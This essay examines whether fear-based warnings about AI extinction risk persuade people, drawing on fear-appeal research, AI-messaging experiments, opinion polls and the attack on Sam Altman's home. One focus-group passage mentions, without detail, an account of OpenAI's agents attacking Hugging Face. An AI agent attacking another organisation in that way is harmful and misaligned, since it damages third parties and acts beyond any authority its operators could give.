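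In the 21 samples that allowed a fair comparison, very frightening messages were no more effective than moderately frightening ones, though the estimate is imprecise. This weakens the engineer's excuse for announcing a 100% risk of a flood, since a moderate warning may persuade people just as well.

Researchers still disagree about fear appeals. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* describes opponents who think these messages trigger defensive reactions and work only in very rare cases. One reason for the disagreement is that most studies measure what people think or intend rather than what they do. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles and found only one that measured behaviour. In that study, adding a fear appeal to a flipchart made no difference to how many people had a tetanus vaccination. Dolores Albarracín, who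 worked on the 2015 analysis, advised against relying on fear alone and said that training people in the skills they need will probably do more in most situations (*Fear-based appeals effective at changing attitudes, behaviors after all*, an American Psychological Association press release on Medical Xpress, 2015).

### A gloomy climate message in 63 countries

Climate change is a better model than individual health for a danger that people can only avert together. In *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024) tested eleven ways of talking about climate change on 59,440 people in 63 countries. They randomly assigned each person to one of the eleven or to a control group that read a literary passage. One group read a "doom and gloom" message about the consequences of climate change.

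That message increased the number of people who said they would share climate information on social media by 12.1%, more than any of the other ten. The information was a tip about eating less meat and dairy, so the gloomy message made people more willing to pass on a remedy. But it appeared to reduce the amount of work they did to plant trees. Participants could search up to eight pages of numbers for certain combinations, and the researchers paid for a real tree for each page completed. Among people who started with low or moderate belief in climate change, the message also lowered support for climate policies.

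Vlasceanu and colleagues suggest that gloom may have made planting a few trees seem futile, which is what the efficacy theory would predict. They also suggest that people may have run out of patience, because the messages that reduced tree planting took the longest to get through and the tree task came last. Two of the other messages that reduced planting were not gloomy. One invited people to work together, and the other asked them to write a letter to a child who would read it in the future. Some of the negative effects remained after the researchers adjusted for time, so impatience may not explain everything, but the experiment is not good evidence that gloom makes people feel helpless.

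A warner probably cannot judge a message by how widely it spreads. Coxon's posts about Anthropic got more than 150 million views, which shows that they were easy to share but is little evidence of what anyone did afterwards.

Vividness has similar limits. In *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026), American parents read AI-written letters presented as coming from the future. The letters made them feel more for people living in 2050 but did not detectably change their support for climate policy or their donations. This is some evidence against the idea, which some readers take from Dupuy, that people fail to act mainly because they cannot picture the catastrophe. In Vlasceanu's experiment, participants wrote a letter to a future reader describing what they were doing about the climate, and this did raise their policy support by 2.6%.

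A study led by researchers at Anglia Ruskin University found that people who felt fear were more likely to back climate policies, while people who felt dread were less likely to (press release, *Climate policy support is linked to emotions*, 2026). Fear may turn into dread when people see no way out. However, the study measured how people already felt, so it cannot show that a hopeless message would have turned their fear into dread.

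### How far this carries over to AI

Unlike a smoker, who can quit, no member of the public can stop superintelligence alone. The remedies in most AI warnings are laws and treaties, so hearers must believe that the treaty would work, that governments could agree on it, and that their own letter or vote would make some difference. A warning can fail if they doubt any of these. Most people also knew how to avoid lung cancer before they saw their first anti-smoking poster, but few have heard of monitoring AI chips, so leaving out the remedy probably weakens an AI warning more than a health warning.

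Other differences may help the warner. Signing a petition or calling a legislator is a one-time action, the kind for which fear appeals have worked best. It is also much easier than quitting smoking.

### Experiments with AI warnings

Some critics worry that extinction stories distract from the harm AI does now. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, using three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain in 2024. Participants read five headlines and their opening lines about catastrophe, present harms or benefits, except for a control group, which read none. Everyone then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how serious they would be.

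The catastrophe headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Concern about bias, misinformation and lost jobs stayed higher than concern about extinction, and the headlines did not consistently lower it. In one of the three experiments, people who had read about catastrophe thought present harms would matter somewhat less, but this did not happen in the next, larger experiment. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the results concern individuals and do not show whether extinction warnings affect what institutions fund or regulate. The headlines also did not differ in whether they presented the catastrophe as preventable.

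An experiment described in *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?* comes closer to doing that. Johanna, a master's student at Oxford, gave 1,200 Americans one of three articles or none. All three articles said future AI might cause a catastrophe through misuse or loss of control. The fear version described only the risks, the hope version emphasised promising efforts to reduce them, and the mixed version moved from fear to hope.

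The fear article raised people's estimates of the danger the most. Among its readers, 9% called the risk of extinction "extremely high", compared with 2% of the control group. It also increased support for a six-month pause in some AI development the most. All three articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI. The hopeful one had the largest effect, apparently because its readers thought regulation would work and found the article more credible. The fear and hopeful articles both made people more willing to look for information and talk about the risks.

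The result for regulation fits the efficacy theory, but the differences between the three articles were not statistically significant. With roughly 300 people in each group, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.23 standard deviations, so it could easily have missed a smaller one. Johanna asked readers to interpret the study with caution because it tested too many things without firm hypotheses. The study's fear article was also not fatalistic, because it described only the risks and did not say that nobody could reduce them.

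Warnings that name a remedy have had some success with sympathetic audiences. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, then answered questions from the physicist Greg Kestin and the audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compared the answers of 89 people before and after. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from about 50% to about 70%. Twenty-nine people raised their estimates, six lowered them and the rest did not change them. People new to the subject shifted most, while none of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates.

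Kestin and Soares asked for the probability if AI companies "proceed largely unimpeded by external intervention". The audience's 70% was therefore an estimate of the danger if nobody intervenes, and did not mean that they thought survival unlikely. The share who strongly agreed that reducing the risk should be a global priority also rose, from 73% to 85%, so greater alarm at least did not make them stop caring about prevention. But the survey had no control group, its respondents had chosen to attend, and they may have felt some pressure to agree with the speaker, who was one of its authors. It also did not measure what anyone went on to do.

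Experts may be harder to persuade. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), AI experts were slightly more concerned after reading texts on AI safety, but the change was too small to rule out chance.

### Whether extinction is the wrong subject for the public

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that campaigners should talk to the public about issues other than extinction. In October 2025 they tested eighteen messages on six themes with 1,063 Americans. Respondents saw the messages in sets of four and were asked which would make them most and least likely to take action, such as signing a petition. Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about extinction came last overall.

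This method ranks messages, so it does not show that extinction warnings have no effect. A ranking is useful to Trippenbach and colleagues, who work for advocacy and campaign organisations that wanted to know where to put their effort. Their explanation is less well supported. They say that a sentence like "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" reminds people of their own death and so triggers psychological defences, a prediction they take from terror management theory. Tannenbaum and colleagues had tested several predictions that researchers draw from that theory about messages that explicitly mention death, and found support for none of them.

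A simpler explanation is that people found the danger hard to believe, and that may have changed. The research firm Engagious held focus groups in July and August 2026 with conservative and liberal men and women, who recorded their reactions as they listened. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that the first script asked people to worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned of it. This persuaded liberals fairly well but not conservatives. The second script replaced their warnings with an account of how OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. Most participants had not heard of the attack, and many were horrified. The firm says that warnings about future dangers no longer seemed like fearmongering.

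Participants supported six specific measures, including government testing and a shutdown switch, whether or not they feared a catastrophe. Conservatives liked these measures better than "more regulation" in general. Focus groups are small, and Engagious changed other parts of the script at the same time, so the Hugging Face story may not fully explain the results. The firm recommends starting with present harms, then describing the attack and future dangers, and finishing with what government could do. This order has a practical advantage over a bare extinction warning because the audience also hears a remedy.

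### Whether people think AI can still be controlled

Public alarm about AI is now widespread in the United States. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, found that 73% of respondents were concerned about a potential threat to human survival and 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports an October poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC. In that poll, 64% said AI was developing too fast, and about eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

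Those answers show what people want. To find out whether they are fatalistic, a pollster would have to ask what they think can still happen. Support for a remedy is a partial clue, because few people would choose a law they thought useless. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) asked 1,007 likely voters in June to choose between policies for advanced AI, and mandatory safety and security standards beat every alternative. The Future of Life Institute (2025) found that half of Americans thought advanced AI very likely to do significant harm if developed without proper safeguards. A majority said that developers should never build AI with the abilities of an expert, or should build it only after confirming that people can control it. The second condition would make little sense to someone who thought such AI impossible to control.

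Americans are much less confident in the people who would have to apply the remedy. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites a Fox News poll from January in which 36% were confident that the federal government could regulate AI properly, down from 39% in 2023. The drop is small enough to be chance, but confidence was low in both years. One liberal woman in the Engagious groups asked who would regulate the regulators. If these polls are a fair guide, many Americans believe that rules could help but doubt that their government can write or enforce them, and only repeating that AI is dangerous does not address that doubt.

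Fatalism may matter more among people with the power to act. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) examined US Senate hearings from 2023 and 2024, in which people from the industry often suggested that AI development was unavoidable. Senator Richard Blumenthal came to treat a pause as unfeasible, although he knew that many experts had called for one. Two of them, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, testified at the hearings. The study attributes his conclusion to a belief in technological inevitability, though he may also have been making a reasonable guess about what Congress would do. Either way, a senator who considers a pause impossible has no reason to draft a bill for one.

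### The attack on Sam Altman's home

In April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Prosecutors charged Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas. According to Gizmodo's *The AI Doomers Who Are Playing With Fire*, he is also accused of hitting the glass doors of OpenAI's headquarters with a chair afterward. Police said he was carrying an anti-AI document. Two days after the first attack, two people supposedly fired a gun near Altman's home. Police released the initial suspects, and nobody has established a motive.

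Abrams (2026), in *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence*, reports that before the attack Moreno-Gama told journalists making a podcast that AI "would likely lead to the end of the human race". She says his manifesto listed AI executives and other leaders to kill and described humanity's coming destruction. If the charges are true, it is reasonable to think that fear of extinction was part of his motive.

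Abrams, who studies extremism at George Washington University, argues that people who expect the end of the world accept more risk and become more willing to support extreme acts. She compares AI fears with the apocalyptic beliefs of Islamic State and of white supremacists who want to hasten society's collapse. She also mentions the Zizians, a cult-like group linked to six deaths, whose leader came to see AI as a threat and embraced violence to stop it. Another of her examples is Ted Kaczynski, who bombed people for nearly twenty years in the hope of destroying industrial society. She accepts that AI leaders must be open about the risks but wants them to rely on facts and avoid "doomerism".

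These cases support her argument to very different degrees, and only the attack on Altman's home is a clear recent example. Kaczynski's campaign ended long before the present warnings about AI. Abrams does not say that the deaths linked to the Zizians were attempts to stop AI. Islamic State and the white supremacists hoped to take part in a final struggle or bring on a collapse, whereas someone who attacks an AI company out of fear of extinction is trying to prevent it.

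In that case the attack followed the warnings, but that does not establish that the warnings caused it. If Quinnipiac's 73% is about right, well over 100 million American adults are concerned that AI threatens human survival, and almost none of them has attacked anyone, so the belief is not enough to make a person violent. It could still have given a violent person a target, or persuaded someone who would not otherwise have attacked. To find out, investigators would need to know what the attacker had read, when he first considered violence and whether he had been drawn to other causes before. Comparing attack rates before and after the warnings spread would also help, but there have been too few attacks for this to show much yet.

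Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, blamed the tone of the debate, telling the San Francisco Standard that "some of the conversation out there is not necessarily responsible." Gizmodo replied that executives spread this kind of talk themselves. Altman said in 2015 that AI would probably "lead to the end of the world", and later that the bad case was "lights-out for all of us". The charge of inconsistency is fair, but it does not answer the question about violence, since executives' warnings could be dangerous too.

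A better answer from people who campaign against superintelligence is that Yudkowsky told his readers in 2022 not to resort to desperate or unethical schemes, and that the airstrikes he proposed in TIME were for governments to carry out. Someone who believes that everyone may die is also in the position of Ezekiel's watchman, who is to blame if he doesn't warn people. Critics can reasonably ask such a person to be accurate, but telling them to keep quiet assumes that the danger is not real.

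But the campaigners' remedy creates a risk of violence. A message of fated doom gives a listener no practical reason to attack an AI executive, because the end would come regardless. A listener who believes a conditional warning thinks the disaster depends on what certain people do, and could conclude that the answer is to stop them by force. The belief that action can still help makes a warning effective, but it does not determine which action a listener will choose. Killing an executive would not meet the condition in any of the warnings discussed here. Other companies would continue, the victim's company would find a successor, and governments would be less willing to listen to the movement that seemed responsible. Warners can state this explicitly when they present the remedy.

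### Choosing the words of a warning

The evidence supports naming a remedy in an AI warning and explaining why it would work. The next step is to give readers a task they can do, which will differ for a senator, an engineer and a truck driver. "Ask your representative to support mandatory testing" is a better ending than "humanity must wake up". Citing an actual incident may persuade people who distrust the executives' predictions. There is little reason to exaggerate the danger, because the extra fear may have no effect.

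A writer who thinks the odds are poor can follow this advice honestly by naming a remedy and saying how likely it is to be adopted, as in "This treaty would probably save us, and I doubt that governments will sign it." It is still unknown whether the stated doubt leads readers to give up or convinces them that governments need more pressure.

None of the AI experiments described here compared a conditional warning with a fatalistic one. Researchers could test the difference by giving two groups the same account of the danger, then telling one that an international agreement could still prevent it and the other that nothing can. They would need about 325 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as the one in the 2015 analysis, 0.22 standard deviations, and nearly 1,600 in each to detect a difference of 0.1. They would also have to measure something that takes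 more effort than stating an opinion, such as writing to a legislator, and check again some months later. Reading a single article for ten minutes does not closely resemble how people hear about AI, which is many times and from speakers who disagree.
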